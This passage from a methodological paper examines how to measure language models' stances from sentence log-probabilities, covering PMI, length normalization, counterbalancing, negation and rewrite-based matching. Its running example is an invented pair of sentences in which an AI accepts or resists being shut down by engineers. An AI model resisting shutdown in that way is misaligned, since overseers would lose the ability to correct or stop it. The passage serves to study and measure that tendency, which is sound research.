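For the shutdown pair, suppose the raw scores of −36.0 for A and −29.7 for B came after the prompt "Asked about being switched off, the AI system said:", and the scores after the neutral prompt "The AI system said:" were −40.0 and −32.0. PMI is then −36.0 − (−40.0) = 4.0 for A and −29.7 − (−32.0) = 2.3 for B. A is about 55 times as probable after the first prompt as after the neutral one, and B is about 10 times as probable, so A has the higher PMI.

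However, PMI measures how much the prompt changes the model's predictions. The gap between A and B is −8.0 after the neutral prompt and −6.3 after the full one, and A's lead of 1.7 in PMI is the difference between these gaps. If a model leaned towards resisting shutdown after every prompt, that lean would be in both gaps and the subtraction would remove it, which would be over-control. This problem doesn't arise with a trivia question, because the answer should depend on the question, whereas a firmly held value may show up whatever the prompt is.

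*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson et al., 2023) identifies a related flaw. PMI penalizes an answer that fits many questions, because such an answer has a high baseline probability. "Honesty is the best policy" would probably be penalized this way, since it is a natural thing to say after many prompts, including neutral ones.

Holtzman and colleagues also tested scoring the same string for every answer. Some of their questions asked for the cause of an event, such as whether a bar closed because "it was crowded" or because "it was 3 AM". They reversed these questions and scored "the bar closed" after "It was crowded so" and after "It was 3 AM so". The scored text had the same length and baseline probability both times, so the raw score, the mean and PMI had to choose the same answer. The largest GPT-3 model was 83.6 percent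 accurate with all three. On the original questions, its accuracy ranged from 82.8 percent with the mean to 89.2 percent with PMI.

A researcher could do the same with a stance pair by quoting each sentence and scoring the words "said the AI system" after it. This would remove any effect of length or word frequency on the scored words, but not the influence of the quoted sentence's style. In Hofmann and colleagues' dialect experiment, the scored adjectives were the same for both dialects, and the dialect of the preceding tweet still changed their probabilities.

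### The results side by side

| Score | A | B | Favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw log-probability | −36.0 | −29.7 | B |
| Mean per token | −3.0 | −3.3 | A |
| Bits per character (lower is better) | 0.85 | 0.89 | A |
| PenLP, $\alpha = 0.8$ | −15.6 | −15.1 | B |
| SLOR | 4.0 | 4.2 | B |
| MORCELA, fitted values for Pythia 12B | 2.5 | 2.8 | B |
| PMI | 4.0 | 2.3 | A |

Three scores favor A and four favor B, so the choice of formula can decide the result. A majority vote wouldn't help, because several of the formulas share the same assumptions. A researcher who chooses the formula after seeing the scores can also choose the result, so it makes sense to fix the formula in advance.

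In an experiment by Huynh, the results depended on the scoring formula. Seven language models played a guessing game, hinting at a hidden pair of objects by picking an option from a short menu, such as a list of sizes. Huynh scored the options with PMI, the raw sum and the mean per token. The top-scoring option often differed between formulas, and Huynh reports two agreement rates, 58.0 and 63.4 percent. Under the raw sum and the mean, hints from one model, OLMo-2-7B, scored about 0.60 for usefulness, clearly better than the 0.46 expected from random choice. Under PMI they scored 0.47, indistinguishable from random. Huynh had chosen PMI in advance, but reported all three results and marked every finding that depended on the formula.

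### Evidence from multiple-choice tests

Multiple-choice questions have right answers, so researchers can use them to test which formula works best, at least for questions of fact. Holtzman and colleagues compared formulas on 16 sets of questions with GPT-2 and GPT-3 models. PMI came first or tied for first on 62 to 87 percent of the sets, depending on model size. One exception was HellaSwag, where a model has to choose the best ending for a passage. The largest GPT-3 model scored 77.2 percent on it with the mean and 53.5 percent with PMI. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong endings are strange in themselves, and PMI subtracts that strangeness even though it helps identify them as wrong.

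Wiegreffe and colleagues questioned whether competition between wordings explains these gains. They reasoned that it can't change a model's choice if too little probability is left for other wordings. If "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, adding the remaining 0.10 to "puddle" for its synonyms would bring it only to 0.45. Listing the options in the prompt and including one or two solved examples usually made the remaining probability small enough to rule out such a change. Yet accuracy didn't always improve, and for some base models it fell.

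They also found that PMI raised accuracy when the prompt did not list the options, but generally lowered it for the strongest instruction-tuned models. For base models, they advise leaving the options out and using normalization. This supports using PMI for the kind of model usually tested with stance pairs. However, the argument about leftover probability does not apply to these pairs, because nearly all of the probability belongs to other text. The two shutdown sentences, for example, together have a probability of about one in eight trillion.

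Later studies have not settled on one formula. *OLMES* (2024), a standard for testing language models, prescribes PMI for some question sets and no normalization for others, based largely on which gave the best scores across 15 models. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) found that dividing by characters often, but not always, beat dividing by tokens on two sets of questions.

Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, looked for the formula that gives the most dependable signal while a model is still in training. They tested 26 small base models on 80 tasks in four European languages. Dividing by characters did best, but it won only 55 percent of its comparisons. PMI was good at distinguishing the small models from random guessing, with a win rate of 66 percent, but this fell to 17 percent for three larger models, and PMI was poor at showing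 steady improvement during training. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the correct setup, so they judged the formulas by properties that a good measurement ought to have. Researchers who study stance have the same problem and could use the same approach.

The study closest to the problem of wording is *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026). It compared an English and a Spanish model that had learned from the same knowledge in different languages. When the models wrote their own answers to a set of science questions, they did almost equally well. When the researchers scored fixed answers by likelihood, the English model appeared to be better, and no formula removed the difference:

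| Score | English model's lead (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Raw log-likelihood | 5.3 |
| Per character | 5.9 |
| Per token | 8.0 |
| PMI | 4.4 |

The researchers attribute the lead to answers phrased in ways to which the models assigned low probability. PMI reduced the lead slightly, and both ways of dividing by length increased it. If normalization can't remove an effect of phrasing when the right answers are known, there is little reason to trust it to do so for value-contrasting sentences.

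### Political texts of equal length

Lerner and Yvon used likelihood scores to measure how predictable the texts of different political parties were for five base models and the instruction-tuned version of each. The texts came from party programs, national parliaments and the European Parliament, and covered 37 languages.

They first divided each text's score by its number of characters, but length still affected the result. Longer texts had fewer bits per character in every model and language, because later words have more context to help predict them. Tjuatja and colleagues' positive $\gamma$ likewise indicates that dividing by length tends to overcorrect. Because the parties' texts differed in length, the remaining length effect could have been mistaken for a political one.

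Lerner and Yvon therefore stratified the party programs and the national debates by length. They sorted the texts into 100 length bands, found the smallest number of texts that any party had in each band, and sampled every party's texts in those proportions, so that each party had a similar mix of short and long texts. Unlike the formulas, this method makes no assumption about how length affects probability, but it discards data. Some languages dropped out, and the Icelandic and Ukrainian programs were reduced to 63 texts per party.

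Differences between parties remained in most languages. Lerner and Yvon ranked five families of parties by bits per character in each of ten languages. The most predictable family received 4 points and the least predictable 0, so a family with no overall advantage would average 2.0. Social democratic parties averaged between 3.0 and 3.3 in all ten models, and nationalist and radical right parties between 0.4 and 0.8.

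These ranks don't show how large the differences are, but the Portuguese programs give some idea. Under the largest base model, Llama-3.1-70B, texts from the Socialist Party averaged 117 bits of surprisal, and texts from the far-right party Chega averaged 141. The difference is about 17 in natural-log units, more than twice the raw gap in the shutdown pair.

Stratification equalized only text length. The parties' texts could still differ in topic, word frequency, sentiment, specificity, register and the names they mention. The models may also have seen more text from some parties than from others during training, and Lerner and Yvon note that the test texts may have been in the training data. So the results show that nationalist texts are less predictable, but not whether their positions are the reason.

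The European Parliament speeches suggest that ideology isn't the whole explanation. The same Llama model had a perplexity of 17.7 on speeches by the social democrats and 17.8 for the main center-right group, but 20.6 for the liberals and 21.0 for the greens. Perplexity was 17.9 for Europe of Freedom and Democracy, a Eurosceptic group on the right, almost the same as for the two largest groups. Lerner and Yvon don't report stratifying these speeches, so length may have played a part.

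The paper describes the differences as unfair. For translation, that description is well supported, because models generally translated the less predictable parties' speeches worse, which is a practical harm whatever the cause. But the differences don't show that the models hold social democratic values.

### Sentiment, hedging, politeness and register

None of these formulas includes a term for sentiment, hedging, politeness or register. Length and word frequency reflect these features only when they involve extra words or rare ones. If "enriches" and "strains" were equally common single tokens, SLOR and MORCELA would make the same correction to "Immigration enriches our towns" and "Immigration strains our towns", and any effect of the warmer wording would remain in the scores.

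Subtracting the score after a neutral prompt can remove such an effect indirectly. If a surface feature changes the log-probability by $b_k$ per unit after the full prompt and by $b_k^0$ after the neutral one, the subtraction leaves

$$(b_k - b_k^0)\, d_k$$

Suppose the hedge in sentence A lowers its log-probability by 1.5 after both prompts. The effect then cancels, so the researcher doesn't have to measure it. But if the neutral prompt resembles a casual chat, where people often hedge, the hedge might lower the log-probability by only 0.5 there. A's adjusted score would then still be 1.0 lower because of the hedge.

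The neutral prompt should therefore suggest the same speaker, setting and tone as the full prompt, and omit only the question at issue. Huynh's first neutral prompt for the guessing game left out the menu, but a model's baseline for each option depends on whether there is a menu and how long it is. The final version kept the menu and removed only the objects that the model had to describe.

Matching the prompts more closely has a drawback when the sentences are about values, because the speaker and tone can imply a stance. If both prompts introduced the AI system as a character in a thriller, the subtraction would cancel the effect of the dramatic wording in "I would stop the engineers", but also much of the tendency to resist that such a character implies.

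## Counterbalanced designs

Counterbalancing can control for a surface feature even when nobody has measured its effect on the log-probability, as with hedging and politeness. The researcher arranges the items so that each surface feature appears equally often on both sides. If sentence A has the extra hedge in half of the pairs and sentence B has it in the other half, the average difference $d_k$ in the additive model is zero. Hedging then adds nothing to the average gap, whatever its effect $b_k$, though it still confounds each individual pair.

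### Crossing stance with hedging

The smallest design of this kind is 2 by 2. It has a plain and a hedged sentence that accept shutdown, and a plain and a hedged sentence that resist it. Suppose a model gives them these log-probabilities (invented, like the earlier ones):

| | Plain | Hedged | Effect of the hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts shutdown | −24.0 | −29.0 | −5.0 |
| Resists shutdown | −25.0 | −30.5 | −5.5 |
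| Accepts minus resists | +1.0 | +1.5 | |

A test author who didn't control for hedging might compare the hedged acceptance with the plain resistance. That gap is −29.0 − (−25.0) = −4.0, which looks like a lean towards resistance. Comparing acceptance with resistance at the same level of hedging gives +1.0 for the plain sentences and +1.5 for the hedged ones. The balanced stance effect is the average of these two gaps, +1.25, which is a lean towards acceptance.

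Averaging two badly matched pairs gives the same figure. Hedged acceptance against plain resistance gives −4.0, and plain acceptance against hedged resistance gives +6.5, for an average of +1.25. So a researcher can write just one pair per topic and put the hedge on the accepting side in half of the topics. Each gap is then about 5 too high or too low, and these errors cancel exactly only if a hedge has the same effect in every topic. Otherwise some noise remains, and the researcher needs more topics to average it out.

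The researcher also has to average the gaps, not count wins as *CrowS-Pairs* does. In the example, the hedge has such a strong effect that it determines which sentence is more likely in both mismatched pairs. Each side therefore wins one pair, and the resulting share of 50 percent hides the lean towards acceptance.

The two stance contrasts, +1.0 and +1.5, differ because the hedge lowers the resisting sentence by 5.5 and the accepting one by only 5.0. This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. The balanced stance effect of +1.25 includes half of the difference, 0.25. That is harmless here, but contrasts of +4.0 for plain sentences and −1.5 for hedged ones would also average +1.25. A model with those contrasts would favor acceptance in plain sentences and resistance in hedged ones, and the average would hide this, so it makes sense to report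 both contrasts.

Averaging also gives the plain and hedged sentences equal weight, although the plain ones are 150 to 250 times as probable. If we instead add the probabilities of the two wordings on each side, as one would to get the probability of a meaning, the plain sentences make up nearly all of each sum and the gap is +1.0. The equal-weight average is better for finding a result that holds across styles, and the sum is better for estimating how often each stance appears in text.

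### Crossing seven features at once

Audits look for seven features, including hedging. With two levels each, these features form $2^7 = 128$ combinations, so a full crossing needs 128 sentences per stance, or 256 per topic, and 12,800 for 50 topics. A language model could write them in an afternoon, but someone would still have to check that each one keeps its intended stance.

Fractional designs use a chosen subset of the combinations. Eight are enough to balance seven features, so that each feature is present in four wordings and absent in four. For any two features, two wordings contain both, two contain only the first, two contain only the second, and two contain neither. However, some effects become impossible to tell apart. In one such design, a sentence contains a hedge exactly when it is either long and polite or short and blunt. Any extra effect of combining length and politeness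 will then look like an effect of hedging. A design with 16 combinations separates the effect of each single feature from the joint effects of two features, but still mixes some of those joint effects with one another.

A researcher who wants only the stance effect can estimate it from eight of the 128 styles of writing, as long as both stances use the same eight. Any effect of wording that is the same for both stances then cancels, including joint effects. However, the researcher loses information about how wording interacts with stance. If the hedged sentences show a larger lean towards acceptance, the cause could be the hedges or the mix of length and politeness that comes with them. The estimated stance effect is also an average over only those eight styles.

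Because the features overlap, some combinations are also hard to write. A hedged sentence can be as short as a plain one only if the writer cuts something else, and few sentences in everyday vocabulary sound formal.

### Reverse-keyed items and option order

Psychologists have long used a form of counterbalancing in questionnaires, because people tend to agree with a statement whatever its content. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate of around 10 percent for this effect in human surveys. To cancel it, questionnaires include reverse-keyed items, for which agreement counts against the trait. A test of neuroticism might pair "I worry about things" with the reverse-keyed "I keep my cool", so that someone who agrees with everything scores in the middle of the scale.

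Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, write this out for a scale with midpoint $m$. If $R_f$ is the average answer to the forward items and $R_r$ the average raw answer to the reversed ones, then

$$\text{trait} = m + \frac{R_f - R_r}{2}, \qquad \text{bias} = \frac{R_f + R_r}{2} - m$$

On a scale from 1 to 5, for example, a model that averages 4.2 on the forward items and 3.6 on the reversed ones has a trait score of 3.3 and a bias of 0.9. Using only the forward items would have given a trait score of 4.2.

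In one study, 56 instruction-tuned models answered a 300-item personality questionnaire. Response bias accounted for 81 to 90 percent of the variation between models, compared with 9 to 16 percent between people. Five models gave the same number for every item. Across 29 tests of personality and risk-taking, the models' answers looked highly consistent when few or no items were reversed, but consistency fell to about zero when the items were balanced. The same could happen with stance pairs: if the hedge is always on the accepting side, the likelihood gaps will agree with one another, but that agreement isn't evidence that the model holds a value.

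Reversing the order of the answer options deals with a different problem, a model's preference for an option because of its position. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six base models whether short German chat messages came from a person or an AI. One of them, OLMo 2, answered "AI" for 89 percent of the messages when the options came in one order and for none in the other. Laubrock therefore averaged the log-odds of the two answers over both orders, which cancels a position preference if it is constant.

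Neither method can replace the other. When Meyer and colleagues flipped the answer scale on every item, the models' bias remained. In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) separated the two kinds of bias by asking eight post-trained models about moral stories in six languages, both whether an act was wrong and whether it was right, with the options listed in both orders. The models favoured the option listed second (0.05 on average), but they more strongly favoured the option that repeated the question's evaluative word (0.08), a preference that reversing the options does not correct.

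In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) applied both precautions when comparing four base models from the Qwen and Gemma families with their instruction-tuned versions, using identical plain prompts. For each item, they read the next-token probabilities of the numbered answers, averaged them over both option orders, and recoded the reversed items so that a high score always meant more of the trait.

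One of their questionnaires, BFI-44, measures personality, and 16 of its 44 items are reversed. All but one of these use an opposite description, such as "tends to be quiet" for extraversion, instead of using "not". The other, PVQ-40, measures values by describing people and asking how similar the respondent is to each. It has no reversed items, so a general tendency to answer "like me" would raise the score for every value.

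Scores for benevolence, universalism and agreeableness rose after instruction tuning in 11 of 12 comparisons. The average rise was about one point for benevolence and universalism, which are measured by PVQ-40, and 0.56 for agreeableness, which is measured by BFI-44. Four of the nine agreeableness items are reversed, so a greater tendency to agree with statements would have had little net effect on that score. Agreeableness still rose in all four models, so the answers probably changed for some other reason as well. A tendency to agree could still explain part of the larger rise on PVQ-40, although the two questionnaires use different scales and measure different things.

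Wording mattered even with these precautions. On the original PVQ-40 items, the value an item targets explained 41.7 percent of the variation in the base models' scores and 61.3 percent in the tuned models'. Song and colleagues then rewrote the items to make the target less obvious, for instance changing "It is important to them to be rich" to a description of someone who wants their bank balance to keep growing. With the rewritten items, the figures were 45.3 percent for the base models and 44.7 percent for the tuned models. Instruction tuning seems to have made the models' answers more consistent with the targeted value when the wording made that value obvious, though four pairs of models are too few to be sure.

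They also scored the log-probabilities of ready-made responses that people's ratings had linked to particular values. The responses answered everyday questions, so this test is much closer to scoring stance pairs. Here the scores for the same three constructs rose in only 7 of the 12 comparisons, and the average change was zero. In the main study, on eight instruction-tuned models, the questionnaires and the response probabilities also ranked the values differently, even when the log-probabilities were divided by the number of tokens. So a carefully balanced questionnaire is a poor guide to which responses a model assigns high probability. But nobody had counterbalanced the wording of the responses, so it is unclear how much of the mismatch comes from surface features.

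### Reversing a sentence with "not"

The easiest way to reverse an item is to insert "not". Consider two pairs in which the first sentence favors accepting a decision:

- "I would accept the decision" and "I would not accept the decision"
- "I would not resist the decision" and "I would resist the decision"

If "not" lowers the log-probability by 3.0 and the model favours acceptance by 1.0, the gaps are +4.0 and −2.0, which average +1.0. The effect of "not" cancels, and so does the difference in frequency between "accept" and "resist", because each verb appears once on each side. But if "not" had no effect on how the model predicted the verb, the gaps would be +3.0 and −3.0, and a researcher could easily mistake their average of zero for neutrality.

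Ignoring the words after the verb, the average gap is half the amount by which "not" shifts the model's preference from "accept" towards "resist". In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of shift for facts, using prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" on six open-weight models, including the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models scored the correct ending above the incorrect one only 45 to 58 percent of the time after negated prompts, compared with 92 to 97 percent after affirmative prompts. Yet "not" shifted the preference in the right direction for 95 to 98 percent of the prompts, though often not far enough to make the correct ending score higher. If values work like facts, the balanced average will usually have the right sign but be too small.

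Laubrock's results are less reassuring. He gave base models 748 pairs of true and false negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", and compared the probabilities of "True" and "False" as answers. His measure, d′, is zero at chance and negative when a model tends to rank false statements above true ones as more likely to be true. The highest possible value was 4.54.

| Base model | d′ on negated statements |
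|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 |

A d′ of 0.80 means that a randomly chosen true statement outscored a randomly chosen false one about 71 percent of the time. For Apertus, the figure was about 27 percent. When the statement came before the question, the two models' d′ fell to −0.14 and −2.13, respectively. Two Gemma 3 base models scored 0.06 and 1.97, but they put less than a third of their probability on the two answer words, so their scores are hard to interpret.

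OLMo 2 and Apertus did contain the information they needed, since a probe (a simple classifier trained on a model's internal states) perfectly separated true negated statements from false ones in every base model. But in OLMo 2 and Apertus, a probe trained only on affirmative statements ranked false negated statements above true ones. It had learned whether the city and the country belong together, regardless of the "not". Laubrock suggests that the models' answers may have followed the same pattern, but he did not check this for individual statements.

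These results came from answers to a question, and sentence probabilities could reflect negation more accurately. Zhou and colleagues tested six models, including an OLMo 2 model, and "not" shifted that model's predictions in the right direction for 97.8 percent of prompts. OLMo 2's weak answers may therefore be due more to the true-or-false question than to negation, much as Hu and Levy found for grammar. Still, the difference between OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 shows that researchers can't assume one base model handles "not" as another does. A sensible check is to score pairs about known facts in the same form as the value pairs, and to use "not" only if the model gets the facts right.

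Post-training largely corrected the answers of OLMo 2 and Apertus on Laubrock's statements, but it doesn't make models handle "not" reliably in general. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked eight post-trained models, including Claude Sonnet 5, questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model had answered the original question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated one 37 to 71 percent of the time, and more often when it had been more confident. If the same is true of values, reversed items will fail most often for the values that a model holds most firmly.

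Negative questions are also ambiguous, since "yes" can affirm either the statement or its denial. Huang and colleagues asked models to begin with "yes" or "no", then checked whether the verdict implied by that word matched the rest of the sentence. The two conflicted in 3.3 percent of replies to plain questions such as "Was what Finn did wrong?" and in 31.3 percent of replies to negative questions such as "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?"

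Contrasting sentences can use opposite words instead of "not". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that models were 52.3 percent accurate on questions with "incorrect" or "invalid", and 33.6 percent accurate when the same questions used "not correct" or "not valid". Part of that difference probably comes from the ambiguity of negative questions, which statements don't share. But opposite words bring back the problem of word frequency, because words like "resist" and "accept" aren't equally common.

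Set phrases can bias a design that uses "not" in both directions. People often write that they will not accept something, but rarely that they will not resist it. If this habit made "I would not accept the decision" more probable by 2.0, the first gap above would fall from +4.0 to +2.0. The average would then be zero, so the design would show no lean towards acceptance.

### Cells that have no natural sentence

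A crossed design needs a sentence for every combination, and some combinations are rare in ordinary writing. A polite threat might be "Would you kindly hand over your wallet, or I shall have to hurt you." A warm statement of contempt might be "It gladdens my heart to tell you how little I think of you." Both are grammatical, but most readers would take them as sarcasm or a villain's dialogue.

Such oddness usually makes a sentence less probable, and in a crossed design it affects only one cell. If it lowered the score of the hedged resistance sentence in the first table from −30.5 to −34.5, the contrast between the hedged sentences would rise from +1.5 to +5.5, and the balanced stance effect from +1.25 to +3.25. More topics wouldn't help if the same cell is odd in all of them. Oddness can also make part of a sentence more probable. Polite threats mostly appear in crime fiction, so after a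 polite opening and the first words of a threat, the model may give more weight to fictional villains and assign a higher probability to the rest of the threat.

Sometimes the added feature changes the stance. "I would not poison my guests" expresses acceptance of a moral rule. "I would probably not poison my guests" leaves open that the speaker might do it, so it no longer expresses acceptance of the rule. Comparing it with a hedged rejection of the rule therefore doesn't measure the same thing as comparing the unhedged versions. Absolute prohibitions may have no natural hedged form. The same problem arises with constitutive features, since a sentence can't express warm affection in a cold tone without losing some of the affection.

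Researchers can't tell from the log-probabilities alone whether a large interaction comes from an odd sentence or from a real difference in how the model treats the two stances. Before scoring the sentences, they can have people rate how natural each one sounds, then drop the worst cells. If no natural sentence existed for hedged resistance, the two plain sentences would still give a stance effect of +1.0. Estimating the missing score would add no information, because applying the hedge's effect on acceptance (−5.0) to the plain resistance score gives −30.0, which makes the contrast between the hedged sentences +1.0 by construction.

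## Matched rewrites

Counterbalancing leaves each pair confounded and relies on the errors to cancel over the whole set. Matching tries to remove the errors pair by pair. The researcher rewrites one or both sentences until they differ in stance and, ideally, in nothing else. In the additive model, every $d_k$ within the pair is then zero, so the gap equals the stance effect $s$ and nobody has to know any $b_k$. Counting how many pairs each side wins also becomes reasonable, because a stray hedge or rare word no longer decides the winner. (Constitutive features are an exception and should stay unmatched.)

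### Matching in psychology and linguistics

People tend to pick flattering descriptions of themselves on personality questionnaires. In the 1950s the psychologist Allen Edwards tried to prevent this by pairing statements that people had rated as equally desirable and making respondents choose one. The Science Museum Group's *Edwards Personal Preference Schedule (revised)*, a catalog entry for the 1959 edition, lists 225 items that measure 15 personality variables, with statements such as "I like to do new and different things".

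Edwards had used ratings from American college students. Diers (1958), in *The stability of social desirability judgments*, collected new ratings from 226 students in British Columbia, 70 Hungarian students and 40 Canadian female delinquents. All the groups broadly agreed on which statements were desirable, and their ratings correlated significantly with Edwards's. Yet the pairs were well matched only for the students in British Columbia. The Hungarians, for example, rated order higher and affiliation lower than the North American students did, so a pair contrasting the two would not be balanced for them.

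Language models probably have the same problem. Two words can be equally common in the corpus behind a frequency list but not in a particular model's training data. A match that holds for one model may therefore fail for another, even if mostly the same words are rare for both.

Matching also doesn't guarantee that a test measures what it is meant to. Stricker (1963), in *A Review of the Edwards Personal Preference Schedule*, reviewed a decade of research and concluded that the questionnaire had reduced the influence of social desirability, but that there was little justification for assuming its scales measured the intended traits. Rodin (1972), in *A further look at social desirability*, argued that matching is partly self-defeating, citing an earlier finding that people get better at telling which statement is more desirable when they have to choose between two. That objection applies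 to likelihood tests that show a model both sentences at once, but not to tests that score each sentence separately, because the context then contains no second sentence to compare.

Psycholinguists, who study how people process language, also match their words and sentences, and their difficulty is the number of features to match. Each discovery about what makes a word easier to read adds another feature, which leaves fewer words to choose from. Cutler (1981) asked in the subtitle of *Making up materials is a confounded nuisance* whether anyone would still be able to run psycholinguistic experiments in 1990. Researchers were still running them, but mostly by matching only a few features. *The Elephant in the Room*, a review of 116 neuroscientific studies of figurative language, found that 86 controlled for length and 69 for word frequency, but only 25 for how positive or negative the wording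 was.

When several sets of items are equally well matched, the choice between them can decide the result. Liben-Nowell, Strand and colleagues (2019), in *The Danger of Testing by Selecting Controlled Subsets*, had about 30 listeners identify each of 1,081 short English words in background noise. They then looked for groups of 50 words that differed in how many similar-sounding words each had but were closely matched in frequency. When they used the listeners' results to choose the groups, they found one matched comparison in which having many similar-sounding words appeared to help recognition and another in which it appeared to hurt. Random selection avoided this bias, but the matched comparisons then often missed effects present in the full set of words. Regression, which uses the features as predictors instead of discarding unmatched words, detected effects more reliably.

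Someone who asks a language model for ten rewrites of a sentence and keeps one has the same freedom. If they look at the log-probabilities before choosing, they can get nearly any gap they want from pairs that all look well matched.

### Matching the shutdown pair

In the running example, A is "I would probably let the engineers shut me down if they asked" and B is "I would stop the engineers from shutting me down". The obvious way to match them is to give B the same hedge and condition:

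- "I would probably stop the engineers shutting me down if they asked"

This has 12 words, the same as A, but it sounds as though the engineers are asking to be stopped. Ending it with "if they tried" fixes that but changes the message. A is then about a polite request and B about an attempt that may come without one, and many people who would agree to the request would resist an attempt made without asking. The rewrite also drops "from" to reach 12 words. "Stop the engineers shutting me down" is mostly British usage, so matching the length introduces a small difference in register.

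Removing the hedge and condition from A works better. "I would let the engineers shut me down" and "I would stop the engineers shutting me down" have eight words each. However, "let" is more common than "stop", and the second sentence still uses the British construction "stop the engineers shutting".

A cleaner solution is to move everything the sentences can share to the front:

- "If the engineers asked to shut me down, I would agree"
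- "If the engineers asked to shut me down, I would refuse"

Call the shared opening $c$. The log-probability of each sentence is $\log P(c)$ plus the log-probability of its last word, so the gap is

$$\log P(\text{agree} \mid c) - \log P(\text{refuse} \mid c)$$

The opening cancels exactly, including any effects of its length, politeness or register that do not depend on the last word. If the differing words came earlier, the cancellation would be incomplete, because the model would predict the later words from different contexts.

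Matching reduces the comparison to a choice between two words, but it doesn't solve the problem of competing wordings. If compliance has more common phrasings than refusal, the pair understates the lean towards compliance. Matched pairs also suit values that come down to a decision better than values such as honesty or compassion, which people express in many kinds of sentence.

### Rewriting twice

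Rewriting by hand is slow, so researchers now use language models to do it, but the models change more than the researcher asked for. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) deal with this by having the model rewrite each text twice. They developed the method to measure how an attribute, such as length or positive sentiment, affects a reward model's score.

Let $R(y_i)$ be the reward for text $y_i$, and let $w_i$ be 1 if the text has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't. There are $n_1$ texts with the attribute and $n_0$ without it. The naive estimate is the difference between their average rewards:

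$$\hat\tau_{\text{naive}} = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,w_i=1} R(y_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,w_i=0} R(y_i)$$

The naive estimate of sentiment's effect includes the effect of every other difference between the two groups. If the negative film reviews also contain more typos, part of that estimate is due to the typos.

Now let $\text{Re}(y, w)$ be a rewrite of $y$ that sets the attribute to $w$. The single-rewrite estimate compares each original with its rewrite:

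$$\tilde\delta_i = \begin{cases} R(y_i) - R(\text{Re}(y_i, 0)) & \text{if } w_i = 1\\ R(\text{Re}(y_i, 1)) - R(y_i) & \text{if } w_i = 0\end{cases}$$

The double-rewrite estimate, which is RATE, replaces the original with a rewrite of the rewrite:

$$\delta_i = \begin{cases} R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y_i, 0), 1)) - R(\text{Re}(y_i, 0)) & \text{if } w_i = 1\\ R(\text{Re}(y_i, 1)) - R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y_i, 1), 0)) & \text{if } w_i = 0\end{cases}$$

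Averaging over all texts gives the effect of the attribute. The rewriting model has now written both texts in each comparison, so if it always corrects typos, neither text has any.

The proof that this works requires two assumptions. Reber and colleagues divide the properties of a text into the attribute $w$, properties $z$ that rewriting never changes (such as topic), and properties $\xi$ that it may change (such as typos). First, they assume that after a rewrite, $\xi$ is a random draw from a distribution that does not depend on the direction of the rewrite. The rewriting model may make different errors each time, as long as it is equally likely to make them in both directions. Second, they assume that the reward is a sum $f(w, z) + g(\xi)$, so that typos lower the reward by the same amount in a positive review as in a negative one.

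Write $\bar g$ for the average of $g(\xi)$ after a rewrite. The expected value of the double-rewrite comparison is then

$$\big[f(1,z) + \bar g\big] - \big[f(0,z) + \bar g\big] = f(1,z) - f(0,z)$$

which is the effect of the attribute alone. For an original that has the attribute, the single-rewrite comparison leaves an extra $g(\xi) - \bar g$. For one that doesn't, it leaves $\bar g - g(\xi)$. If half of the texts start on each side, the average error is half the difference in $g(\xi)$ between the two groups of originals. A single rewrite therefore removes only half of this part of the confound.

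### Typos, length and sentiment

Reber and colleagues tested the estimators on film reviews by estimating the effect of an attribute that should not matter, whether a review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel, and had GPT-4o rewrite each review to change whether it started with one. One review with 30 percent of its words misspelled had a reward of −7.6. Its rewrite started with a consonant and scored −5.6, because GPT-4o had also fixed the spelling. A second rewrite, which started with a vowel again, also scored −5.6. The single-rewrite estimate for this review is −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, which wrongly attributes the effect of the typos to the vowel. The double-rewrite estimate compares the two rewrites, so it is −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0.

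The same thing happened across the dataset. The naive and single-rewrite estimates moved further from zero as the share of misspelled words grew, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

In another test, the researchers used a sentiment classifier in place of a reward model and estimated the effect of length on its score. Length should have almost no effect on whether a review sounds positive. They resampled the reviews in steps, so that the share of long reviews rose from half to all among positive reviews and fell among negative ones. The naive estimate rose sharply with this artificial correlation. Both rewriting estimates stayed near zero, although the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards as the correlation grew. So a single rewrite can be nearly good enough when the rewriting model's unrequested changes have little effect on the score.

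Reber and colleagues then applied the method to several leading reward models. The naive estimates were much larger than the double-rewrite estimates for length, complexity and helpfulness, but smaller for sentiment. They conclude that the well-known bias of reward models towards long answers may be mainly an artifact of naive evaluation. One model designed to reduce this bias also improved on its predecessor by less than the naive estimate suggested. Bharadwaj and colleagues also compared rewrites with rewrites, and found only a modest preference for wordier answers.

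### From rewards to log-probabilities

To use the method on stance pairs, we can replace the reward $R(y)$ with the log-probability that a base model assigns to $y$, and let $w$ be 1 for sentences that accept shutdown and 0 for sentences that resist it. Suppose a rewriting model turns A into "I would refuse to let the engineers shut me down" and then turns that into "I would agree to let the engineers shut me down". Suppose also that these two sentences have log-probabilities of −30.5 and −29.9 (invented for this example), and that starting from B produces the same two sentences in the opposite order.

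| Comparison | Accepts | Resists | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive: A and B | −36.0 | −29.7 | −6.3 |
| Single rewrite, starting from A | −36.0 | −30.5 | −5.5 |
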